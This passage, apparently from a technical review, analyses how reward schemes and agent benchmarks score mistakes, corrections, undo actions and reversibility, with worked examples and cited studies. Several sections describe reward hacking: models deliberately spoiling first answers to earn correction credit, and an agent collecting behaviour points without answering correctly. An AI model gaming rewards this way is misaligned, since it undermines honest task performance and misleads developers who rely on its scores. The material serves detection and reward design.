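Octopus scored one point higher than the best ordinary training and took 28% less time per step, because it generated half as many responses. Choosing the pairs carefully scored 3.1 points higher than choosing them at random.

Balancing responses that end right with responses that end wrong also guards against the exploit. If half of a group ends wrong, the average reward is at most 0.5, so a response that is right both times, which earns 0.75, always scores above average. This protection disappears when every response ends right. If 12 of 16 responses are right both times and the other four correct a mistake, the average is about 0.81, and training discourages the 12, including their right first answers. This assumes that the second stage keeps the reward of the first, as the paper's description suggests.

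The masking would work for actions, since a training program can ignore the tokens of a mistaken command as easily as those of a wrong answer, but the recombination would not. If one agent mistakenly enabled roaming on the home line and another did not, records in the second half of the second agent's run would contradict the first half of the first agent's run. A developer would instead have to restore the environment to its state just after the mistake and let the agent continue from there.

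### Setting the payments so that mistakes cannot win

A scheme can also give the first answer part of the credit and set the rewards so that a deliberate mistake never earns more. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to answer a question, write an objection to their own answer, judge whether the objection's answer is right, and then give a final answer. They report that models in their own code had learned to spoil the first answer so that there was something to correct.

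Their reward gives 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right judgement of the objection and 1 for a right final answer. The final payment doubles if the first answer and the objection were both wrong, since the model then has to find the answer itself. The reward deducts 0.5 for giving up a right answer and 0.5 for rejecting a right objection and ending wrong. If the model judges the objection correctly, the totals are:

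| First answer | Objection's answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.1 |

Under the main reward, a deliberate mistake can at best tie with answering correctly throughout, and any chance of failing to fix it makes its expected reward lower. This margin is small, and one variant in the paper reversed it by halving the reward for a right first answer and adding 0.3 for corrections the model made itself. The variant gave 1.9 for being right throughout and 2.7 for an unaided correction, yet its first answers were right 70.6% of the time, against 71.0% with the main reward, a difference of one question in 327. So a reward that favours deliberate mistakes doesn't always produce them,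 at least within the 150 training steps of this single run.

Abbasloo and Cheng ran three checks for exploitation. First-answer accuracy did not fall when they compared models at the same training step. About 40% of final answers merely copied the objection in the models rewarded for judging it, compared with 69% in a model rewarded only for its first answer. Malformed answers stayed below 2% in every model but one.

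The exception was a version of SCoRe trained with α = 10 on Gemma-2 9B, a small open model. About 5% of its first answers were malformed, and its first-answer accuracy rose from 27.0% to only 32.9%, while the other training methods reached about 37%. A developer should investigate a pattern like this, but it may be harmless, because SCoRe is designed to hold first answers in place for the first half of training. On another model, Qwen3-8B, SCoRe raised first-answer accuracy as much as the other methods did.

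The paper notes that its checks cannot detect a model that refuses valid corrections, and in its own results, training made Qwen3-8B much more likely to refuse them. The model accepted correct objections 84.1% of the time before training and 53.3% after. It also became better at keeping a correct answer against a wrong objection, which it did 53.3% of the time before training and 88.9% after. Final accuracy still rose from 63.5% to 75.8% because the original model had given in too easily.

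### Charging for needless and failed corrections

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correcting unsafe text. The model can write a special command that deletes a chosen number of its most recent tokens, and then continue. A second model judges the result.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes safe text without backtracking | +1.0 |
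| Deletes unsafe text and continues well | +1.0 |
| Deletes unsafe text, but the continuation is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was safe | −0.5 |
| Leaves unsafe text in place | −1.0 |

A successful correction earns the same reward as a clean response, so a model gains nothing by making mistakes deliberately. If 90% of corrections succeed, a response that needs one earns 0.88 on average, which is less than a clean response earns. The difference shrinks as the model gets better at correcting, and a model that always corrected successfully would have no reason to avoid mistakes.

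The penalty for needless backtracking keeps the model from deleting text that has only a small chance of being unsafe. If 90% of its corrections succeed, deleting a passage has a higher expected reward than keeping it once the chance that the passage is unsafe exceeds about 44%. Even a failed correction scores higher than leaving unsafe text in place, so the reward always favors trying to correct unsafe text.

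Equal reward for clean and corrected responses is reasonable here, because the system can hold text in a buffer and remove the deleted part before the user sees it. Equal reward would be too generous for mistakes that an agent cannot fully reverse.

### Paying only when the final result is right

Another safeguard is to give bonuses only in runs that succeed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) used this for an agent that answers questions by searching. The first version of the reward instead added points for good behaviour, such as grounding answers in evidence, to points for correctness. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly right answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was collecting the behaviour points without answering correctly.

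The revised reward multiplies the behaviour points by a gate that depends on correctness:

**reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(behaviour points)**

The gate is F1·σ(F1), where F1 measures how well the answer's words match the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In a later comparison, a run without the gate did worse than the gated version but did not collapse. These results come from one developer's project, and the reward had no bonus for corrections. The agent's actions were searches, which leave nothing to undo.

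Giving a correction bonus only to runs that pass the final check would stop an agent from earning it with repairs that don't lead to success. An agent could still make a deliberate mistake, fix it, succeed and collect the bonus. With a bonus of 0.2 and a perfect final answer, the total reward is about 1.15 instead of 1, so a deliberate mistake raises the expected reward if the agent can still succeed more than 87% of the time. If the bonus has no cap, the agent can collect it several times in one run. A run that leaves damage can also qualify if the final check misses it.

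Two other problems arise when the agent fails and the gate closes. Penalties inside the gate disappear, so a penalty for leftover damage belongs outside it. A good repair earlier in the run also earns no bonus, though the bonus might have been meant to fix this same weakness in outcome rewards. Verma warns that on tasks the agent almost never solves, the gate blocks nearly every behaviour reward.

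### Bonuses for undoing an action

None of these experiments paid an agent for reversing a change to its environment, but the same arithmetic applies. In the roaming example, with a step cost of 0.05 and a grader that checks only the travel line, run B, which undoes the error, scores 0.05 less than run C, which leaves it, and 0.10 less than the clean run A. A bonus b for the undo must therefore exceed 0.05 for B to beat C, and stay below 0.10 for A to beat B. If the mistake takes m actions and the repair takes k, the safe range is

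**k·c < b < (m + k)·c**

If steps carry no penalty, any bonus for corrections makes a mistake followed by an undo worth more than a clean run.

Deducting points for damage left in place avoids this problem. Any deduction above 0.05 puts C below B, and no deduction puts B above A. The deduction usually requires no more information than the bonus does, because a grader that rewards an undo must already detect whether the agent restored the home line after changing it.

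### A procedure for adding a correction bonus

1. Work out the total reward for a clean run, a run that corrects an error and a run that leaves the error in place. They should rank in that order, with a clear gap between the first two. If a deduction for leftover damage achieves this, leave the bonus out.
2. Check whether the bonus adds credit to the action that caused the error. If it does, exclude that action from training in runs that earn the bonus, or give each turn its own reward.
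3. Train a second model without the bonus, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps. An improvement over the original model is not enough, because ordinary training usually reduces errors and can hide some deliberate ones.
4. For both models, log how often the first attempt is right, how often each kind of error occurs, how many errors the agent corrects, how many corrections were needless, and how often the agent rejects a valid correction. Log final success separately from the reward.
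5. Look for corrections that become more common while first attempts become less accurate than in the model trained without the bonus. A growing gap between first and final accuracy is ambiguous, since both real correction and deliberate mistakes produce it.
6. Read a sample of corrected runs, starting with tasks that the agent used to get right the first time. The clearest sign of the exploit is reasoning that reaches the right answer, or names the right phone line, just before the agent does something else and promptly fixes it.

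## Checking benchmark rules

Benchmark rules can also favour run C over run B. The simplest check is to score runs A to D by hand. Most agent benchmarks do not penalize an undo. Many also do not detect a missing undo, and a few count actions in the score, which puts B below C.

### Grading the final state

τ²-bench tests only particular conditions on its telephone tasks. On others, the grader replays a reference solution on a clean copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. Four other widely used benchmarks also grade the state that the agent leaves:

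- BFCL multi-turn, part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gives an agent several requests in a row. After each one, the grader compares the whole simulated system with a reference and checks that the agent made the necessary lookups.
- AppWorld runs tests for the changes a task requires and for changes it should not cause.
- WebArena puts an agent on working copies of websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. The grader checks the agent's answer or looks for particular content on the site.
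- SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report and the project's code. The grader runs tests that fail until the bug is fixed, plus tests that already passed and should still pass.

| Benchmark | Error undone exactly (run B) | Side effect left in place (run C) | Stopping to report (run D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, particular conditions | No cost | Missed unless a condition covers it | Fails |
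| τ²-bench, full database check | No cost | Caught | Fails |
| BFCL multi-turn | No cost within the same turn | Caught | Fails |
| AppWorld | No cost | Sometimes missed | Fails |
| WebArena | No cost | Missed unless the check covers it | Fails, unless the task is meant to be impossible |
| SWE-bench | No cost | Caught only if a test breaks | Fails |

An exact undo carries no penalty, but two kinds of repair can still fail. In BFCL, a repair can come too late. If the agent enables roaming on the wrong line and fixes it only after the customer's next message, it has already failed the check at the end of the first turn. A full database check can also reject a repair that compensates for an error without reversing it. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight, cancels it and books the right one. If the database keeps a record of the cancelled booking, it no longer matches the reference, and the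 run fails just as it would if the agent had left the wrong booking in place.

Whether a grader catches run C depends on how much of the state it checks. AppWorld's tests check for unwanted changes, but Dokme and colleagues found that the tests often missed an error left in place. This is possibly because a test must allow payment records to change when the task requires a payment, and may then miss a second payment. SWE-bench relies on the project's own tests. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers added tests to SWE-bench, found wrong patches that had passed, and saw the leaderboard order change.

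Run D almost always fails. So does an agent that turns off roaming on the home line and then hands the unfinished request to a human, because the customer still has no data. Liu notes that BFCL does not score the turn on which an agent should ask a question, so asking gets no credit there either.

TAU-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, has an odd exception. When the reference solution only reads the database, any run that ends with the database in its original state passes. An agent that changed something by mistake, reversed it and gave up would pass, while an agent that left the change in place and reported it would fail. Ranking the first agent above the second is sensible, but an agent that did nothing would also pass.

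### Comparing actions with a reference path

If run A is the reference path, the strictest rule passes A and fails the other three, because it requires the whole sequence to match. Giving credit for each matching position helps little, because one extra action shifts everything after it. Runs B, C and D each match the reference only in the first two positions. This rule gives no credit for the mistake, the undo or any of the correct actions that follow, so a run that solved the customer's problem scores the same as one that gave up.

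The longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that appears in both runs in the same order with gaps allowed, avoids this. Runs B and C contain all six reference actions in order, and run D contains two. The score then depends on what the designer divides the length of this list by.

| Run | Matching positions | Common subsequence ÷ reference length | Common subsequence ÷ longer run |
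|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| D | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

B ties with C when the score is divided by the length of the reference, because extra actions then carry no penalty. Dividing by the length of the longer run penalizes them and puts B below C. Neither score depends on the state of the home line.

A designer can also list key states that a run must reach, instead of a path, such as roaming on for the travel line and then working data. B and C tie again, unless the list also requires roaming to be off on the home line at the end. Forbidden states need more care. If roaming must never be on for the home line, B fails along with C, because B had it on for one action.

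Another option is to store several accepted routes and use the best match. This works well for harmless differences in order but poorly for repairs. If a customer has three lines, an agent could choose either of two wrong ones and might notice the error one, two or three actions later, so covering this one mistake requires six more routes.

*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser match for agents that work with images and tools. Its program turns each tool call into a line of text and measures how similar it is to each reference call to the same tool. It then pairs the calls one to one for the best overall fit and discards pairs that are too dissimilar. The pairing ignores when a call happened, so a call that the agent got wrong early and right later can still earn credit. Recall is the share of reference calls that are paired, and precision is the share of the agent's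 calls that are paired.

Run A has four tool calls, B has six and C has five, since messages to the customer don't count. All three runs get a recall of 1.0, but precision is 0.67 for B and 0.80 for C. The late correct call counts in full, but the undo still lowers the score.

Text similarity can also hide the mistake in this example. Two commands to enable roaming that differ only in the line number are nearly identical as text, so the program may well pair the wrong command with the right one. An agent that changed only the home line and never noticed the mistake could then get full recall and full precision. Zhou and colleagues measure the similarity of matched calls separately, but one wrong digit might barely lower it. They also have four language models judge whether the agent completed the task, which gives some protection.

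In the reported results, the highest-scoring model had a recall of 0.63 and a precision of 0.26, so it made about 2.4 calls per reference call. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest precision, 0.48, but a recall of only 0.19, because it made about 0.4 calls per reference call. These figures don't separate repairs from wasted calls. The references contain no repairs, because the model that prepared them removed failed and redundant calls. Low precision is therefore a poor reason to call an agent wasteful unless someone has read its extra calls.

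### Counting actions against a human

ARC-AGI-3 charges for actions more heavily than most benchmarks. It consists of 135 small puzzle games, each with several levels, and the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. For each level that an agent completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score as

**(human baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)²**

with a maximum of 1.15. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize ranks those who completed the level by how few actions they took and uses the upper median, which is third place out of either four or five. Later levels carry more weight within a game, and no game can score above 100%.

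An action is any command that affects the state of the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the agent's own software don't count. Some games offer an undo command, which ARC Prize's *Actions* lists as the seventh action. Undoing changes the state of the game, so it counts under this definition. Making a mistake and undoing it therefore adds two actions, while rejecting the same move during reasoning adds none.

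The table treats the roaming task as a hypothetical level with a baseline of six actions. It compares ARC-AGI-3's rule with success weighted by path length (SPL), the robot navigation measure that inspired the rule. SPL scores a successful run as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed run as zero.

| Run | Actions | Success only | SPL | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
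| A | 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that completing the level depends only on the travel line. They also count every step of the roaming example as an action. ARC-AGI-3's definition of an action, read literally, would exclude lookups and messages, so run A would have only two actions, enabling roaming and changing the phone's setting. With a baseline of two, run B would score 0.25 and run C would score 0.44.

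The rule also changes when an undo is worth making. If a run takes *a* actions when the agent leaves the mistake, and k more when it undoes it, undoing has the higher expected score when

**p_undo > p_leave × ((a + k) ÷ a)²**

For runs B and C the multiplier is (8/7)² ≈ 1.31. If the agent has more than about a 77% chance of succeeding without undoing its mistake, undoing it would lower the expected score, even if that guaranteed success. Under SPL, which doesn't square the ratio, the threshold is 87.5%.

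In a puzzle game this is reasonable, because a misplaced block does no harm once the level is over. In robot navigation, a wrong turn only adds the distance back. A customer's account is different, because a change to the roaming setting on the home line remains after the task ends. A designer who uses an efficiency score for that kind of work needs a separate check for leftover changes.

OSWorld-Human applies a similar ratio to desktop software. It adds human reference runs to the OSWorld benchmark and weights each success by the human's steps divided by the agent's. With a six-step reference, runs B and C would score 0.75 and 0.86, as under SPL. These references are efficient solutions with no allowance for mistakes, whereas ARC-AGI-3's baseline comes from people who were still learning the game, so it includes some of their wrong moves. If a typical player made one mistake and undid it,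 the baseline would be eight steps and run B would score 1.0.

### Why ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Counting actions penalizes an agent that blindly tries every option and gives people and machines a common measure. The foundation also argues that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards in the environment. It squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions because a linear score would give 50% to an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person, which it considers too generous.

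The foundation lists changing course in response to unexpected results among the abilities it wants to measure. The score measures this indirectly, because an agent that never corrects itself will often fail to finish a level. But a correction earns credit only for helping the agent finish, and the actions it takes count against the score.

Critics objected at launch that the score doesn't show how many levels a model completes, and that it compared models with a strong player. The first objection still holds. In a five-level game, a model that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%.

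ARC Prize has largely answered the second. The original baseline was the second-best player, and scores were capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a median baseline and a higher cap, and gave luck as one reason for the change. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution, however well they played afterwards. The two changes raised scores by only about half a point for both humans and models.

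The penalty for an undo also depends on the length of the level. One mistake and its undo reduce a perfect score to 0.51 if the baseline is five actions, 0.83 if it is 20 and 0.92 if it is 50. The higher cap gives strong players some slack as well. With a baseline of 50, every run of 46 actions or fewer gets the maximum of 1.15, so an agent that could finish in 40 can make three mistakes and undo them at no cost. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which puts the limit at 43 actions.)

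That slack now matters, because the best models play more efficiently than most people. At launch in March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores as of December:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's adapter |
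|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in what the model carries forward. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapter preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on.

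Memory plausibly affects revision, because an agent that forgets why a move failed may try it again, and each attempt counts. Extra thinking, which isn't counted, can make up for some of this. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it needed much less thinking. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that it scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off.

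Agents can also keep their own records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests ideas about a game with short batches of actions and records the ideas it has ruled out in a file. The system scored 75.56 on the public competition leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Writing to the file doesn't count as an action, so the rule favours agents that learn as much as possible from each mistake. None of these results shows how often the agents used the undo command.

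### Limits built into the environment

An environment can make a repair impossible even if the scoring formula allows it. Turn caps are the most common limit. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. With a median of six, all four roaming runs would stay well under the limit of 30.

The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow would get at most 4% for the level anyway. But the levels come in sequence, so if the cut-off ends the game, the agent also loses its chance at the remaining levels. In a five-level game, an agent stopped on the second level misses three levels that carry 80% of the weight. An agent that understood the game late, after many corrections, could therefore lose much more than 4%.

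Whether a turn cap matters depends on how often agents reach it. Hsu and Lu (2026) allowed 300 turns for each customer-service task in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*. The longest of their 864 runs took 150 turns, so the cap caused none of the failures.

More importantly, their environment has no operation for restoring an earlier state. After each run, the grader compares the final database with one produced by the reference solution. If the roaming task worked this way, only run A could pass. An agent that had changed the home line could not do run B, and it would fail whether it finished the customer's request, stopped at once or explained what it had done. Such a benchmark can measure how well agents avoid errors but not how well they recover from them, and its final score doesn't reward honesty after an error.

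A tool that works only once has a similar effect. If the agent could enable roaming only once per conversation and did so on the home line, it couldn't then enable it on the travel line. Turning roaming off again on the home line would be good practice, but the agent would still fail the task. A test of recovery therefore has to separate errors the agent could have fixed from those it couldn't, as *SecondChance* does.

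### When the grader never runs

Some runs fail because the benchmark never grades them. TAU-bench calculates a score only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran nine models on TAU-bench's airline tasks with two kinds of agent software. Tool-Calling was built for the benchmark, and Generalist was built for many kinds of task. Generalist usually finished by sending the customer a closing message and exiting, so the customer seldom got to send the stop signal. Without that signal, the grader didn't run and HAL stored the attempt as a failure. Liu found that the benchmark had graded 98% of the Tool-Calling runs and 51% of the Generalist runs.

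Liu then graded the missing runs by replaying the agents' recorded actions under the benchmark's own rule. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and a 13-point gap between the two agents closed. Much of the gain came from tasks that a run passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 newly passing runs on those tasks, the agent had made the required change itself, so HAL had recorded real successes as failures.

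This kind of error can reverse the ranking of the roaming runs. If run B ended with an unsolicited closing message, it would score zero however well the agent had repaired the account, while a run in which the agent handed the customer to a human would still be graded. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that agents do badly when they take time to fix things, even though the closing message caused the zero.

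HAL's records contained another error that could mislead anyone counting repairs. The grader carries out the reference actions to find the correct final database, and the environment added those actions to the same list as the agent's. They appeared in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the list showed the complete correct sequence even though the agent had made no tool calls. In a run like D, where the agent enabled roaming on the wrong line, the record would make it look as if the agent then enabled it on the right one. A program searching for corrections would wrongly count this as a recovery. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings, but they have not changed the archived records.

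Updating a grader can cause similar trouble. τ²-bench has a command for rescoring old runs with new grading code. For four files of telephone tasks, the command rebuilt the environment without the tools that operate the customer's phone. Actions such as switching on data roaming had no effect, and the files' scores dropped by 59 to 82 points without an error message. Even a correct update can change how models rank. After an announced fix to the grading of τ²-bench's banking tasks, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

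### A checklist for reading a benchmark's rules

1. Write out four runs of one task: clean, corrected, error left in place, and stopped with a report. Score each by the published rule. If the third scores at least as high as the second, the benchmark gives agents no reason to clean up.
2. Find out when the grader checks the state. A check after every turn fails a repair that comes one turn late.
3. Take a run that passes, add an unrelated change to the environment and grade it again. If the score stays the same, the check doesn't cover that part of the state.
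4. Test a repair that leaves a trace, such as a cancelled booking, as well as one that restores the state exactly.
5. If the benchmark uses a reference path, check whether extra actions lower the score and whether a late correct action counts. Also try a call with one wrong identifier, which should not match.
6. If it counts actions, find out which actions count, where the baseline comes from, and whether the score is squared or capped. Then work out what one mistake and its undo cost on a short task and on a long one.
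7. Check that the environment allows the repair. Look for missing undo commands and tools that work once, and ask what share of runs reach the turn limit.
8. List the endings that trigger grading, and ask what share of runs the grader scored. Count the rest as ungraded, not as failures.
9. See whether an agent can earn anything by reporting an error it cannot fix. If not, measure honesty separately.
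10. Compare scores only if they come from the same version of the grader and the same agent software. Before counting corrections in the logs, confirm that the agent itself took every action listed there.

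## Checking whether reversible actions are favoured

An agent can undo a mistake only if the action was reversible, so its choice of action matters before anything goes wrong. A developer can therefore check whether a reward or evaluation scheme gives agents any reason to choose reversible actions.

Suppose an agent has to clear outdated files from a project folder. It can delete them outright, which takes four actions, or copy them to a backup first, which takes five. Both routes leave the folder in the same state and pass 90% of the time. If the grader checks only the folder, both have an expected score of 0.90. If each action also deducts 0.05, the expected score is 0.70 for deleting outright and 0.65 for copying first. A grader that compares the whole file system with a reference could fail the run that made a backup, because the backup is an extra change.

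This can change once the scheme deducts something for damage. Let e be the chance that the agent deletes a file the user still needs, d the chance that it notices, D the deduction if the file is missing at the end, and r the number of actions it takes to restore the file. Making the backup takes one extra action, so copying first has the higher expected score when

**e·d·(D − r·c) > c**

The last two rows of the table use D = 1 and assume that the agent notices every error and needs one action to restore the file.

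| What the scheme scores | Delete outright | Copy first |
|---|---|---|
| Final folder only | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Final folder and step cost | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Folder, step cost and damage, 2% chance of error | 0.680 | 0.649 |
| Folder, step cost and damage, 10% chance of error | 0.600 | 0.645 |

Copying first is the better choice here once the chance of error exceeds about 5.3%. If the agent notices only half of its errors, that threshold doubles. An agent that never checks its work gains nothing from the backup.

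Small simulations show both indifference to reversibility and a preference for the shorter route. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid with two equally rewarded goals, only one of which the agent could leave after reaching it. The policy trained on the task had no preference between them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move. With no other penalty, it took the shortest route, which pushes the box permanently into a corner.

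### Charging for lost options

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty for making other states harder to reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

**R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]**

where N is the number of steps from x to y, the maximum is over all the ways the agent could act, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is the agent's best chance of ever getting to y. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state that is a certain ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

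The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

**d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)**

The agent's reward is then the task reward minus β·d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The roaming example has four states, because each of the two lines can have roaming on or off. Suppose γᵣ = 0.99 and the agent enables roaming on the home line. If one command can reverse that, d is about 0.005, because two of the states are now one step further away. If no command could reverse it, those two states would be unreachable and d would be about 0.50.

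An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Any irreversible change incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. The measure also failed in the box grid. Pushing the box in either direction is strictly irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of it, so both routes incurred the same penalty. Relative reachability gave a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, and the agent took the longer route.

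The main objection to such penalties is that some tasks require irreversible acts. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette whatever its reward, while a penalty allows it if β is low enough. Suppose an irreversible act has d = 0.5, a detour around it reduces the reward by 0.05, and completing the task earns a reward of 1. Then β must be above 0.1 to make the detour worthwhile, and below 2 to permit the act when there is no detour.

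That range may be less comfortable than it looks, because d depends on how the designer describes the states. Every state counts equally, so losing many temporary files could outweigh losing one contract. Krakovna and colleagues chose β in each experiment by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best true performance, which included safety. A developer can do this only with a separate way to measure the damage.

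The choice of baseline determines whether the penalty also encourages repairs. Suppose the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. With γᵣ below 1, the agent incurs a small penalty at every step while roaming is on for the home line, so it has a reason to switch roaming off. But it incurs the same penalty for the travel line, so it also has a reason to undo the change the customer asked for. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In one of their tests, an agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break.

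Their remedy is to compare each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. Each change then incurs the penalty once, which removes the reason for offsetting but also the reason for repairs. Switching roaming off on the home line recovers none of the earlier penalty and adds another 0.005 when γᵣ = 0.99. This version therefore favours reversible actions but gives the agent no reason to reverse them.

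The exact calculation needs the reachability between every pair of states. That is feasible in a small grid but not in a company's database.

### Learning the way back

Eysenbach and colleagues instead trained a second policy, the reset policy, to undo what the first one did. The first policy receives the task reward, and the reset policy receives a reward for returning to a starting state. Before each task action, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could return to a starting state after that action. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate is the probability of a successful return. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.

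In the grid with two goals, this kept the agent away from the goal it couldn't leave. In a simpler grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly.

The omelette objection applies more strongly here, because the threshold blocks an action no matter how valuable it is. The method assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the best outcomes, which isn't true when the task is to send an invoice. The estimates can also be wrong in unfamiliar states, so the researchers trained several estimators and compared cautious and permissive ways of combining them.

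### Sorting actions before the agent takes them

Waghmare and Sufi define five classes of action for agents that use ordinary software. They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Restoring the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
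| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone | 115 |

These labels are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148 labels with AI help and agreed with 75. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable, but the reviewer judged only two tools to be restorable. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see a change before the agent reversed it.

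Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the labels by carrying out actions and trying to undo them. They used Git (which records versions of files), a small database and three web browsers.

| Action | Draft class | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Save a version in Git | R1 | The undo was exact, except that during an unfinished merge it lost the record of the merge |
| Create a database table | R2 | Deleting the table usually restored the earlier state, but with automatic numbering it left an empty internal table |
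| Update a database row | R4 | The database's own rollback came too late, but saved values restored the row if nobody had changed it since |
| Close a browser tab | R3 | Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved plain text and Safari did not; none recovered an unsaved rich-text draft |

The leftover table supports the "compensable" label, while the lost merge record shows that Git's "restorable" label needed a condition. The other two results show that the right label can depend on what someone saved beforehand and which program the agent is using, so a single label per tool will sometimes be wrong.

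The classes can also determine when an agent must get a person's approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs through a gate that requires approval for any action in R2 to R4 and also checks for data leaving the system. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, about 0.5% more than the 1,895 times under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The gate covered all 29 actions that the researchers could link to successful attacks, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. That whole difference came from treating web requests as possible leaks, so it is not evidence for the classes themselves.

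A gate like this can change which route an agent prefers, because asking for approval is also an action. The specification lets a deployment treat a change to a private file as restorable if its software first confirms that a copy has been saved. In the folder example, suppose deleting outright required approval but deleting after making a copy did not. Both routes would then take five actions, so the step penalty would no longer favour the irreversible one.

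### Whether anyone scores the means of rollback

An agent can also make a change easier to reverse by keeping the right records. If two agents pay the same bill correctly, but only one saves the transaction number needed for a refund, a final-state grader gives them the same score. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, note that AppWorld and TAU-bench check whether an action was correct, but not whether someone could trace and undo a wrong one. Of the 435 works they surveyed, only 27 offered any kind of rollback, including restoring an agent's memory and compensating for a half-finished workflow, so reversing an outside effect such as a payment is rarer. The survey covers agents that keep information between sessions, so its figures may not hold for agent research in general.

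Evidence from deployed software is similar. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) graded public evidence about recovery in 50 systems, including harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). Only 19 of 128 reports from real use described a full recovery, and there was no evidence of working compensation in any harness. People may be more likely to report failed recoveries than successful ones, so the true success rate could be higher.

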